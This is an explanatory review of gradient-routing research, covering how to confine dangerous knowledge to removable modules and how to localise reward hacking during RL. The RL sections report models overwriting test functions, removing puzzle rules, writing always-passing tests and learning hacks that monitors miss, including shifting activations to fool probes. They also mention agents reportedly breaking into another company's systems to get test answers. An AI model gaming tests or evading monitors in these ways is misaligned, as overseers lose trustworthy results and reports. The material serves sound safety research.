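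Suppose a model's answer is a + b, where a comes from its general parameters and b from a removable part. Both start at 0, and the right answer to a virology question is 10. Ordinary training raises both equally, to 5 and 5, so deleting the removable part still leaves an answer of 5, halfway to the right one. If a mask blocks the gradient for a, training raises b to 10 and leaves a at 0. Deleting the removable part then returns the answer to 0 and removes everything the model learned about the question.

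Cloud and colleagues call their procedure "Expand, Route, Ablate". They add units to certain layers, train the model from scratch with the masks in place, and then delete the added units. Finetuning for a few steps on harmless text repairs the damage from the deletion.

The researchers first tested routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the stories. When all of these were labelled, filtering removed the knowledge most robustly. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of it than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. However, routing made the model worse at the other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of data they routed.

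In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues used gradient masks to route only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on biothreat-related text and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. The damage was greater on biothreat text only after 32 steps of repair training on web text and some retraining on two biothreat documents. The loss was then 0.182 above its original value on biothreat text and 0.032 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 tokens from the calculation barely changed the biothreat figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. Still, a rise of 0.182 increases perplexity by only 20%, which is much less than we would expect if the model had lost its knowledge of virology.

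### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced selective gradient masking, which computes every gradient normally, then sets the gradients of the protected parameters to zero just before the update. The original method instead masks the gradients of activations, which stops the signal partway back through the network. This distorts the updates to earlier layers, and it doesn't protect the weights that carry a block's output to the residual stream.

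In every layer, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP block's hidden units for the unwanted subject. How they trained the model on each example depended on the example's label.

| Example | Parameters used to predict | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
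| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for harmless examples gives the model practice at working without the reserved parameters, so deleting them later does less damage.

The researchers used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so a successful method should have a high figure for biology and low figures for everything else.

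| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models gained on general topics because the saved compute went to more text about those topics. Masking removed the most biology knowledge: an ordinary model could match what remained with about 1% of its compute, compared with 4 or 5% for the filters. But masking did far more damage to the related sciences than the weak filter did, so it is attractive mainly to a developer who would otherwise use the strict filter.

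Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by training a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove its ability in Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 / 144 million, or 0.7%. For filtering, it would be 100% by definition, because a model trained on filtered data learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

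Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the model's size increased from 8 million parameters. Filtering matched masking at removing Spanish only when all of it was labelled. But Spanish is an easy case, because it overlaps with English far less than virology does with the rest of biology.

The removal also survived considerable retraining. Shilov and colleagues finetuned the Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until the models matched an ordinary model on biology. They compared this with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which corrupts a trained model's activations on the unwanted subject.

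| Method | Finetuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model may have taken longer to recover partly because it was worse in general. It took about as long as a weakly filtered model with the same loss on general topics. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which the researchers take as a sign that the deletion removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

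A more serious problem affects developers who want to offer the full model to vetted biologists. With the settings used in the main test, the model was poor at biology even before the deletion, and an ordinary model could match it with 15% of the compute. Much of the apparent removal was therefore a failure to learn. Looser masking, which let biology text update more of the shared parameters, made the full model much better at biology, and an ordinary model then needed 70% of the compute to match it. The removal was somewhat less thorough, with 12% of the compute enough to match the model after the deletion.

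### A core and several modules

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) are a version of the method designed to produce both a full model and restricted ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, start with a standard transformer and add several small MLPs alongside the MLP block in each layer, one for each dual-use subject. They call the original block the core and the additions auxiliary modules. The output of the combined block is

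h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no learned router, so the developer sets the switches. In the 800-million-parameter model, the core has 6,400 hidden units per layer and each module has 640.

On a training batch about virology, the model uses the core and the virology module to make predictions. The batch always updates the module, but it updates the core, the attention blocks and all the other shared parameters only with a certain probability, called the auxiliary spread.

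Every batch of general text uses and updates the core. With a second probability, called core robustness, the program also turns on and updates one randomly chosen module. This trains the core to work with or without a module on. On real data, Roland and colleagues set the auxiliary spread to 0.5 and core robustness to 0.2.

### Compute ratio

Raw losses are hard to compare across subjects and model sizes, so Roland and colleagues convert them to compute ratios. They record an ordinary model's loss on each subject throughout training and fit a smooth curve to it. Another model's compute ratio on a subject is the fraction of that training run the ordinary model took to reach the same loss.

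Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and its loss on virology after s steps is 10 × s^(−0.1), which gives a final loss of 3.16. If a model with its virology module removed has a loss of 3.39, the ordinary model reached that loss after 50,000 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.5. A loss of 3.98 corresponds to 10,000 steps and a ratio of 0.1. A ratio above 1 means the model with the module removed has a lower virology loss than the fully trained ordinary model.

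Complete removal doesn't bring the ratio down to zero, because general language skills help with any subject. In an experiment with children's stories, models trained on filtered data still scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen. A removal method should therefore be judged by whether it lowers the ratio as far as filtering does.

On the same stories, raising the auxiliary spread probability from 0 to 1 improved general performance from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89 because the core had learned those topics too. With the core robustness probability at 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with all the modules off and only 0.87 with one on. With that probability at 1, the core depended on the modules, and the score with all of them off fell to 0.79.

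### Tests against filtering and unlearning

The stories came from a set of 2 million with 48 labelled topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics, including alien encounters, their own modules in a 26-million-parameter model. They compared it with five filtered models, one trained on only the other 44 topics and four that each added one of the four topics to those 44. They also tested MaxEnt, which finetunes a finished model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible, and low-rank adapters, which are small additions trained after the main run. The last column shows the ratio on removed topics after brief finetuning to recover them.

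| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering in every column. MaxEnt seemed to remove some knowledge, but finetuning restored nearly all of it.

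The 800-million-parameter test used more realistic subjects. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. GRAM again performed about as well as five separately filtered models on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, with a fifth of the training compute. However, GRAM matched them on kept subjects only when it was trained on text about those subjects three or four times as often as that text's share of the data, and on less general text to compensate.

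To test whether the removed knowledge could be recovered, Roland and colleagues finetuned each model on 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. But half a million tokens is 1.3% of the text available on each subject, and an attacker seeking virology knowledge could download far more. The researchers expect that a larger budget would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. The Wikipedia models recovered fully after about 90 million tokens, which supports this expectation.

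The researchers also multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1 instead of switching the module fully on or off. As they raised the number, performance on the module's subject rose steadily to about that of an ordinary model, while performance on general text stayed flat. A developer could therefore grant partial access to a subject.

Four modules that switch on and off independently give 16 capability profiles. Filtering would need a separate training run for each. GRAM's modules worked together even though training had never switched on more than one at a time, and virology performance was the same with all four on as with the virology module alone. The reported tests cover six of the 16 profiles (no modules, each module alone, and all four), but none with two or three modules on.

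### Low-rank adapters do nearly as well

A low-rank adapter leaves a trained weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. In the 800-million-parameter model, W has 1,600 × 6,400 = 10.2 million weights, while A and B together have about a million. Roland and colleagues first trained a model on general text only. They then froze its weights and trained an adapter for each subject on a mixture of that subject and general text, so text labelled as dangerous never changes the shared weights.

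With fully labelled data, the adapters matched GRAM on general text, on the subjects kept and removed, and in resistance to finetuning. They are also simpler to use, because the main training run is ordinary training on filtered data. When the researchers built GRAM's modules as adapters instead of small MLPs, the results hardly changed, so the differences between the two methods come from how they train rather than from the modules' architecture.

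GRAM did better than adapters in two situations. Switching on all four adapters at once made the model worse at every subject, and adapters handled missing labels poorly. In a forum version of their paper, Roland and colleagues call these "two isolated experiments" and say they can't be sure GRAM's advantages are general. But the main test favoured adapters, which may not have enough capacity to learn a subject from much more data. Adapters currently look like the better choice for a developer with good labels and a few subjects that customers rarely need together.

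### Missing labels and absorption

In the test with missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and adapters treated the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM switched on every module for it and updated all the parameters. After the researchers switched off the modules, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two scored 0.99.

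The proposed explanation is absorption, the tendency of unlabelled examples to be learned in the module where similar labelled examples were routed. According to Cloud and colleagues, labelled examples create useful features in the module, and those features then help to predict similar unlabelled text. This leaves less error to correct, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing.

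The toy model with the answer a + b behaves this way. Suppose labelled and unlabelled virology examples alternate. A labelled example raises only b, while an unlabelled one raises a and b equally, so b grows about twice as fast as a. Training stops when a is 3.3 and b is 6.7, and deleting b, the removable part, leaves 3.3. A filter that missed half the examples would leave the full 10, because the general parameters would keep learning from the unlabelled half until the error was gone.

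Cloud and colleagues report two findings that fit this explanation. First, they trained a model in which predictions of the token " California" could update only one entry of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only " California". Second, DEMix failed to remove the forest stories unless every one was labelled. Unlabelled stories in DEMix don't pass through the expert for forest stories, so that expert can't absorb them.

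Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. In their bilingual model, unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger relative updates to the reserved parameters than English text did. But the two languages produced updates of similar size in the rest of the network, which is hard to reconcile with the tiny leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The model they measured had trained with perfect labels, so the result shows which parameters unlabelled text would update once the module has specialized, but not how a module forms when many labels are missing. Roland and colleagues did not test the mechanism directly and describe it as a hypothesis.

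The labels in these tests were also missing at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss a document that doesn't look dangerous, such as a chemistry forum post that describes a toxin without naming it. Such a document resembles the labelled ones less, so the module may not absorb it. Roland and colleagues list labelling errors that depend on content as future work.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

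Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones. They compared GRAM, adapters and filtering in the profile that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects. GRAM and adapters stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, performance on general text held steady, while the compute ratio on removed subjects fell. They think small models improve on every subject mainly by learning general language, which removal doesn't affect, and larger ones learn more subject-specific material.

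Roland and colleagues point out that, despite this trend, larger restricted models remain better in absolute terms at the capabilities the method removes. The largest ordinary model used about 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest, so even a small fraction of its training compute is a large amount.

The evidence is thinnest for the largest models. The researchers trained three models of each kind at the smaller sizes, but only one of each kind at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters. GRAM's virology result at 5 billion was also suspiciously good. The researchers trace it to a change in how the program combined gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller models, gradients from general text had leaked into the modules' updates and weakened them, so the researchers had compensated by showing GRAM more of the dual-use data. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed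 the leak but kept the extra data.

A check at 200 million parameters supports this account. Fixing the leak raised GRAM's ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 but changed its ratio on removed subjects only from 0.70 to 0.69. However, the check used one run with the leak and one with it fixed, and the dotted line in the graph for 5 billion parameters is the researchers' guess at the correct value. The trend in removal is probably sound, because the fix hardly affected removal, but the trend in kept capabilities is less certain.

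All of these results measure how well models predict text. Loss usually tracks performance on practical tasks, but nobody has shown that a GRAM model without its virology module would be less useful to someone planning an attack. Roland and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not applied the method to its production models. They expect this would take considerable engineering.

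*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters, though these add adapters to an already trained model instead of training one from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) studies removing hazardous knowledge from mixture-of-experts models.

### Removing single documents

GRAM needs a separate module for every subject, which would be impractical for millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) solves this by letting documents share units in different combinations. Its main model has a billion parameters. Each MLP block has 500 units that are always on, called the backbone, and 8,000 others, called sinks. Every source of text, such as a Wikipedia article, switches on its own fixed set of 100 sinks. The program picks the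 set by using the article's title as the seed for a random number generator, so it doesn't have to store 6 million lists of sinks.

Ghosal and colleagues let every article update the backbone and rely on interference to keep facts specific to one article out of it. What the backbone learns from one article is soon overwritten by others. An article's sinks are active for far fewer articles, so they keep the information better. Once the sinks have learned a fact, little error remains for the backbone to learn from. Facts that appear in many articles still accumulate in the backbone.

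The researchers tested the model with a truth ratio, the probability it gives to a correct answer divided by the average probability it gives to plausible wrong ones. They treated a ratio above 1 as knowledge of the fact. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, truth ratios for facts found only in the original article mostly fell toward zero, but the model retained facts that also appeared elsewhere. Retraining the model without the article produced closely matching results. Two unlearning methods based on further finetuning reduced the model's knowledge of both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

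Ghosal and colleagues trained a second model that treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With the books' sinks turned off, this model learned the rest of the text from finetuning on part of it no faster than a model that had never seen the books. By contrast, an ordinary model that had unlearned the books through finetuning recovered them within ten steps. The model with sinks averaged 56.0% accuracy on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard transformer, so the design did not measurably reduce accuracy at this size.

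Storing shared facts in the backbone is a drawback when the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge. A publisher who withdraws one article wants the model to keep what other articles also report, but an overseer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of nerve agents needs the shared facts removed too. If each chemistry paper is a separate source, the facts that many of them repeat will be in the backbone. The overseer would have to define all text about nerve agents as one source, as the researchers did with Harry Potter. That would make the method much more like GRAM, but without GRAM's limits on updates to the shared parameters.

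As with Monet's experts, anyone with a copy of the weights could switch a source's sinks back on. Deleting the sinks instead would also remove units that other sources use. Two articles, each with 100 of the 8,000 sinks, share an average of 1.25, so deleting one article's sinks barely affects any other article. But deleting the sinks of 80 random articles would remove about 63% of the pool.

Consistent labels matter here too. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which introduced the underlying design, found that the design isolated repeated passages less well when half of the repetitions had inconsistent labels. The developer also has to choose the sources before training. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to remove knowledge that matches none of them, such as a hazard nobody recognised until the model was finished.

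## Isolating unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning

Gradient routing can also target behaviours that a language model learns during reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. One such behaviour is reward hacking, where the model scores highly without doing what the developer intended. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, which learned to overwrite the function meant to test its code. *Steering RL training* reports that after similar training the model overwrote the function 79% of the time, although nobody had prompted it to.

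Reward hacking may also cause harm outside training. Wong and colleagues mention it as one suggested explanation for why agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

### Why a penalty can teach undetected hacks

A monitor can read each attempt and subtract points when it detects a hack, but any kind of hack it misses then becomes the most rewarding option. Ward, Hu and colleagues illustrate this problem in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* with a model that answers simple questions. A correct answer earns 1 point, but the reward is flawed because intensifiers such as "actually" and "indeed" earn an extra 0.1 each in answers about colour. The monitor subtracts 10 points when it detects "actually" or two other intensifiers, but it misses "indeed".

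| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Reward | Flagged | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |
| A banana is actually green | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 |

The penalty leaves "indeed yellow" as the best answer, and the penalized model learned to use "indeed" consistently. A reward advantage of 0.1 is enough to teach this because the program compares answers to the same question and divides the differences by the spread of the rewards.

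A monitor's errors do less harm if the model can't predict them. In Wong's coding task, an attempt earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flag costs 3. If a monitor is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, a hack earns an average of

0.9 × (3.5 − 3) + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. Allowing for false alarms, it earns

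0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest attempts therefore receive more reward. But if the monitor always misses one kind of hack, that kind receives a reward of 3.5 every time, however accurate the monitor is overall.

Wong and colleagues found the same pattern in training. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as realistic monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. When the judge was another language model, hacks accompanied by reassuring explanations became more common. When the monitor was a probe on the model's activations, the model first exploited the probe's existing mistakes, then its activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores. Penalizing flagged attempts can therefore damage the monitor an overseer relies on. Dropping those attempts from training instead prevented this shift, but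 the model still learned hacks that the probe missed.

Penalties can work, however. *hacktrace* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a probe-based penalty nearly eliminated hacking. In a task where the model wrote biographies and could gain points by inventing facts, Wong and colleagues suppressed the hacking with a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier examples. But they conclude that no method they tried eliminated hacking without affecting performance.

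### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues tested an alternative in 2024, using an agent with 273,000 parameters on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent could walk to a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or to a ghost, which they didn't. They could identify only some of the squares it reached, and the agent could tell in advance which ones. In ordinary training, it earned a point for reaching either square but lost a point if the researchers could see that it had reached the ghost. It learned to avoid the ghost when they could see, and to walk to it when they couldn't and it was closer than the diamond.

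For their alternative, Cloud and colleagues gave the agent a diamond module and a ghost module and rewarded it for reaching either square. When they could identify the square it reached, they let that attempt update only the matching module and trained a gate to switch that module on. Other attempts updated the whole network. After training, they used the diamond module alone. With 5% of squares identifiable, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many identifiable squares.

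Cloud and colleagues describe this as avoiding Goodharting, in which training on an imperfect measure leads a model to exploit the measure's flaws. They used their partial knowledge of the squares to decide which module learned, but not how many points the agent earned. The approach requires one module to behave sensibly by itself, and they warn that this is not always the case.

### How GRAFT divides the updates

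Gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT) adapts this idea to pretrained language models. Ward and colleagues freeze the model's original parameters and add two small MLPs, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, beside the MLP block in every layer, much as GRAM adds its modules. Both adapters initially output zero, so the model starts out unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, each adapter has 64 hidden units per layer, and together they increase the parameter count by about 0.7%.

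The model attempts the main task with both adapters on. The monitor then determines which adapters learn from each attempt, without changing its reward.

| Attempt | Adapters switched on | Update to retain adapter | Update to forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, not flagged | Both | Normal | Normal |
| Main task, flagged | Both | None | Doubled |
| Anchor task | Retain only | Normal | None |

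A flagged attempt changes only one adapter instead of the two that an unflagged attempt changes, so without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged hacks less strongly than unflagged ones. This would amount to a hidden penalty.

The anchor task trains the retain adapter to work alone, as it must once the developer deletes the forget adapter. Ideally, the anchor task resembles the main task but offers no opportunity to hack.

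Low-rank adapters separated the behaviours less well than these small MLPs did, probably because two low-rank adapters add to the same weight matrix, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If each adapter could be any matrix, every unflagged attempt would change Δ₁ and Δ₂ identically, so the two would tend to learn the same things. Separate MLPs have their own hidden units, so they can learn different things.

### The Qwen3-8B experiment

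Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on an arithmetic puzzle presented as code. Given the numbers 44, 19 and 35 and the target 98, for example, the model has to write an expression that uses each number once, such as 44 + 19 + 35. It returns its solution and the test that checks it, and earns full reward if the two agree.

The model was first finetuned on examples that included hacks, so that it would sometimes try them. It can cheat by returning a test that always passes, removing the rule about using each number once, or replacing the puzzle with an easier one. The monitor catches every hack of the first kind and none of the others.

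| Model | Attempts with a hack |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Reward penalty | About 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the tests that always pass, but the model learned to remove the rule about using each number once. A developer who could see only the monitor's flags might have concluded that this model didn't hack. With GRAFT, the full model used the flagged hack freely and didn't develop the unflagged ones. Deleting the forget adapter removed nearly all the hacking. Adding and deleting an adapter without routing wasn't enough to do this.

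The model also learned the intended task under GRAFT. Ward and colleagues report that its solve rate on puzzles that couldn't be hacked was about 16 percentage points above the starting model's, although the rates in an appendix, 79.2% and 60.2%, differ by 19 points. Most of this gain probably came from training on the puzzles, because training only on the anchor task, a set of ordinary programming problems, improved the solve rate only slightly. Leaving out the anchor task made no significant difference.

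The forget adapter sometimes affected other tasks. On a different set of programming problems, the starting model hacked 11.5% of the time. The full GRAFT model hacked 39.6% of the time, mostly by writing the expected answers into its code, a hack that had been impossible in the puzzles. Deleting the adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%, which suggests that the adapter had learned something broader than a single hack. But in four of five versions whose format differed more from the puzzles, the full model hacked about as often as the starting model, and deleting the adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 points.

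### What the incentive argument leaves open

If flagged hacks lose c points, an unflagged hack scores c points more than a flagged one that is otherwise equally rewarding. GRAFT removes this advantage, and with it the direct incentive to fool the monitor. In the banana task, "actually yellow" and "indeed yellow" both earn 1.1 points, so the reward doesn't push the full model to replace one with the other.

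However, the developer deploys only the retain adapter, which never learns from flagged hacks but does learn from unflagged ones. If the full model often answers "indeed yellow", those answers earn a high reward and update both adapters, so the deployed model could still learn the hacks the monitor misses. Some other process has to prevent this, and Ward and colleagues propose three candidates.

First, the model may not explore other hacks once a flagged one earns it full reward. This fits the Qwen3-8B experiment, in which the unflagged hacks never spread. Second, the forget adapter may already make unflagged hacks likely, leaving little for the retain adapter to learn from them. Third, an unflagged hack may strengthen features already in the forget adapter, an effect called absorption.

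The evidence for the last two explanations is limited. In some smaller experiments, the full model kept using unflagged hacks, so a lack of exploration can't explain GRAFT's success in those experiments. Ward and colleagues looked for absorption in the sizes of the updates to the two adapters, but did not find the clear separation that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

### Six small environments

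Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, on six tasks, including the banana task, adding numbers, sorting lists and repeating a phrase. In each task, half the prompts offered no opportunity to hack. When they penalized or dropped flagged attempts, the resulting models hacked almost exclusively in ways the monitor missed. GRAFT produced less hacking than any other method they tested, and the deployed model did better than the original one on the intended tasks.

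These experiments are a less clean test of the incentive argument, because the researchers didn't use a separate anchor task. Instead, they ran the retain adapter on the same task as an anchor and penalized it when the monitor flagged a hack. These anchor attempts made up a fifth of the total, so the monitor affected the deployed model's reward. In another version, they used the prompts that couldn't be hacked as the anchor and dropped the penalty. The deployed model still didn't hack, even with 16 main attempts for every anchor attempt, but some of its improvement on the intended tasks may have come from the anchor prompts.

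Without an anchor, these small models' performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the original model's in a third. A realistic anchor may be hard to find, because a developer who could guarantee that a task had no loopholes would have less need for GRAFT. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that people can check.

GRAFT also depends on detected and undetected hacks having enough in common. In the addition task, the monitor originally caught "indeed" and missed the other intensifiers. When the researchers reversed this, so that the monitor missed "indeed" and caught the others, the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time. GRAFT still worked on two other tasks after a similar swap, which Ward and colleagues attribute to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the hacks.

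A developer might not be able to predict which case applies. Before training, about 81% of the hacks in the addition task contained "indeed", so the swapped monitor could have missed up to 81% of them. In the banana task, the monitor initially missed 80% of hacks, yet GRAFT worked.

GRAFT can also fail when hacking replaces honest attempts. In one version of the sorting task, the model copied the unsorted list even when this earned no extra reward. It produced no correctly sorted lists for training to reinforce, so GRAFT couldn't teach it to sort. A penalty did slightly better because it discouraged copying.

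### Finetuning Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts

The largest test used no reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of stronger models working on coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks. They labelled a random fifth of the hacking examples and let these update only the forget adapter. Almost all the other examples, including the unlabelled hacks, updated both adapters, while a random 1% updated only the retain adapter.

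They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with exploitable flaws, using a prompt that told it to look for shortcuts. After they deleted the forget adapter, the model never hacked. The untrained model hacked on about 30% of tasks, as did a model finetuned on perfectly filtered examples. Without routing, the model hacked on about 80%. GRAFT solved about as many tasks correctly as perfect filtering did.

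Zero hacks in 99 attempts is compatible with a true hacking rate of up to about 3%, and the researchers trained only one model per method. They also point out that ignoring an instruction to hack may not be desirable, since the model isn't doing what its user asked.

Without that prompt, nearly every method, including the version without routing, led to hacking on fewer than about 5% of tasks. The version without routing also solved more tasks than GRAFT did. The experiment also provides little evidence about evasion. The recordings were fixed, so the model couldn't discover new hacks in response to the monitor, and random labels left no particular kind of hack hidden.

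### Imperfect monitors and simpler alternatives

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary of the GRAFT work, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors. In the reinforcement learning tests, the monitors followed fixed rules with blind spots that the researchers had chosen. A language model used as the monitor would make less predictable mistakes, including false alarms. If it flagged an honest solution, only the forget adapter would learn from that solution, and the developer would later delete what the adapter had learned. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, an independent test from 2026, points out that earlier gradient routing work varied the number of missing labels but not the number of false alarms.

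In the same test, two adapters were meant to separate hacks in Qwen3-4B with no attempts labelled during training. Invented pairs of honest and hacking solutions were used to give the adapters different starting weights. Deleting one adapter reduced hacking from 52.9% to 19.5%. When the starting directions were reversed, the remaining model still hacked only 22% of the time, so the pairs may have contributed little. Each figure comes from just 32 prompts.

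Inoculation prompting, one of the simpler competing methods, adds an instruction to hack during training and removes it afterwards, so that the model associates hacking with the instruction. It reduced hacking less than GRAFT did in the main Qwen3-8B experiment, but matched GRAFT when only half the puzzles could be hacked. That setup may be closer to ordinary training, in which many tasks have no loophole.

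*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method that leaves the reward unchanged and penalizes changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt during training. Hack rates stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%, and accuracy was at least as good. Unlike GRAFT, the method doesn't confine hacking to a removable part of the model.

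## Whether a function stays where training put it

GRAM and GRAFT are useful only if changing the parameters that carry a function changes the function, and if the function is still in those parameters when the overseer needs it. Researchers have tested both conditions mainly on ordinary models, where they have to find a function's location after training. The results are discouraging, but only some of the problems also apply when training sets the location.

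### Editing a fact away from where the model stores it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts learned by GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the input for "Space Needle" cut this to 0.1%. The researchers then restored the original activations a few layers at a time, and treated the layers that raised the probability most as the ones that carry the fact.

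They next made the model give a false answer using ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in one MLP block. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in layers with large tracing effects. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

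ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and used other editing methods. In those tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

An edit in one layer may override what other layers add to the residual stream, so an overseer who only wants to correct an answer may not need to know where the fact is stored. The location matters more for removing a fact, because the layers that originally stored it may still contain it after an edit elsewhere. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the layers that look up a fact rather than the later ones that extract it for the answer, because an attacker might find another way to extract it.

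### Editing when the location is known

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose which weights in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters would learn the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and used gradient masks so that each group's text updated only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied unlearning methods to try to remove the details of three groups.

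To score a method's precision, they calculated how often its changes singled out a weight assigned to those groups over one that wasn't. Random changes would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method that was given the location and could change only the assigned weights scored 0.915. The existing method still suppressed the addresses almost as well.

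Boglioni and colleagues then finetuned the models on other people's details and repeatedly prompted them for the removed details. The method that used the known location leaked the fewest email addresses, but it did no better than the best existing method on numerical details. The test was also mild, because the finetuning appears to have changed only the last two layers, which contained none of the assigned weights.

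Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with Qwen2.5-7B in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. They taught the model invented facts through known sets of parameters, apparently either its original weights or a low-rank adapter. A localization score identified where facts were stored almost perfectly, at 0.981 on the same kind of scale. But when they made the model unlearn 36 facts, changing the adapter worked better for 35 of them, and only 17 were unlearned better by changing the parameters that stored them. If each place held half the facts, changing the adapter worked better for every fact stored in the original weights.

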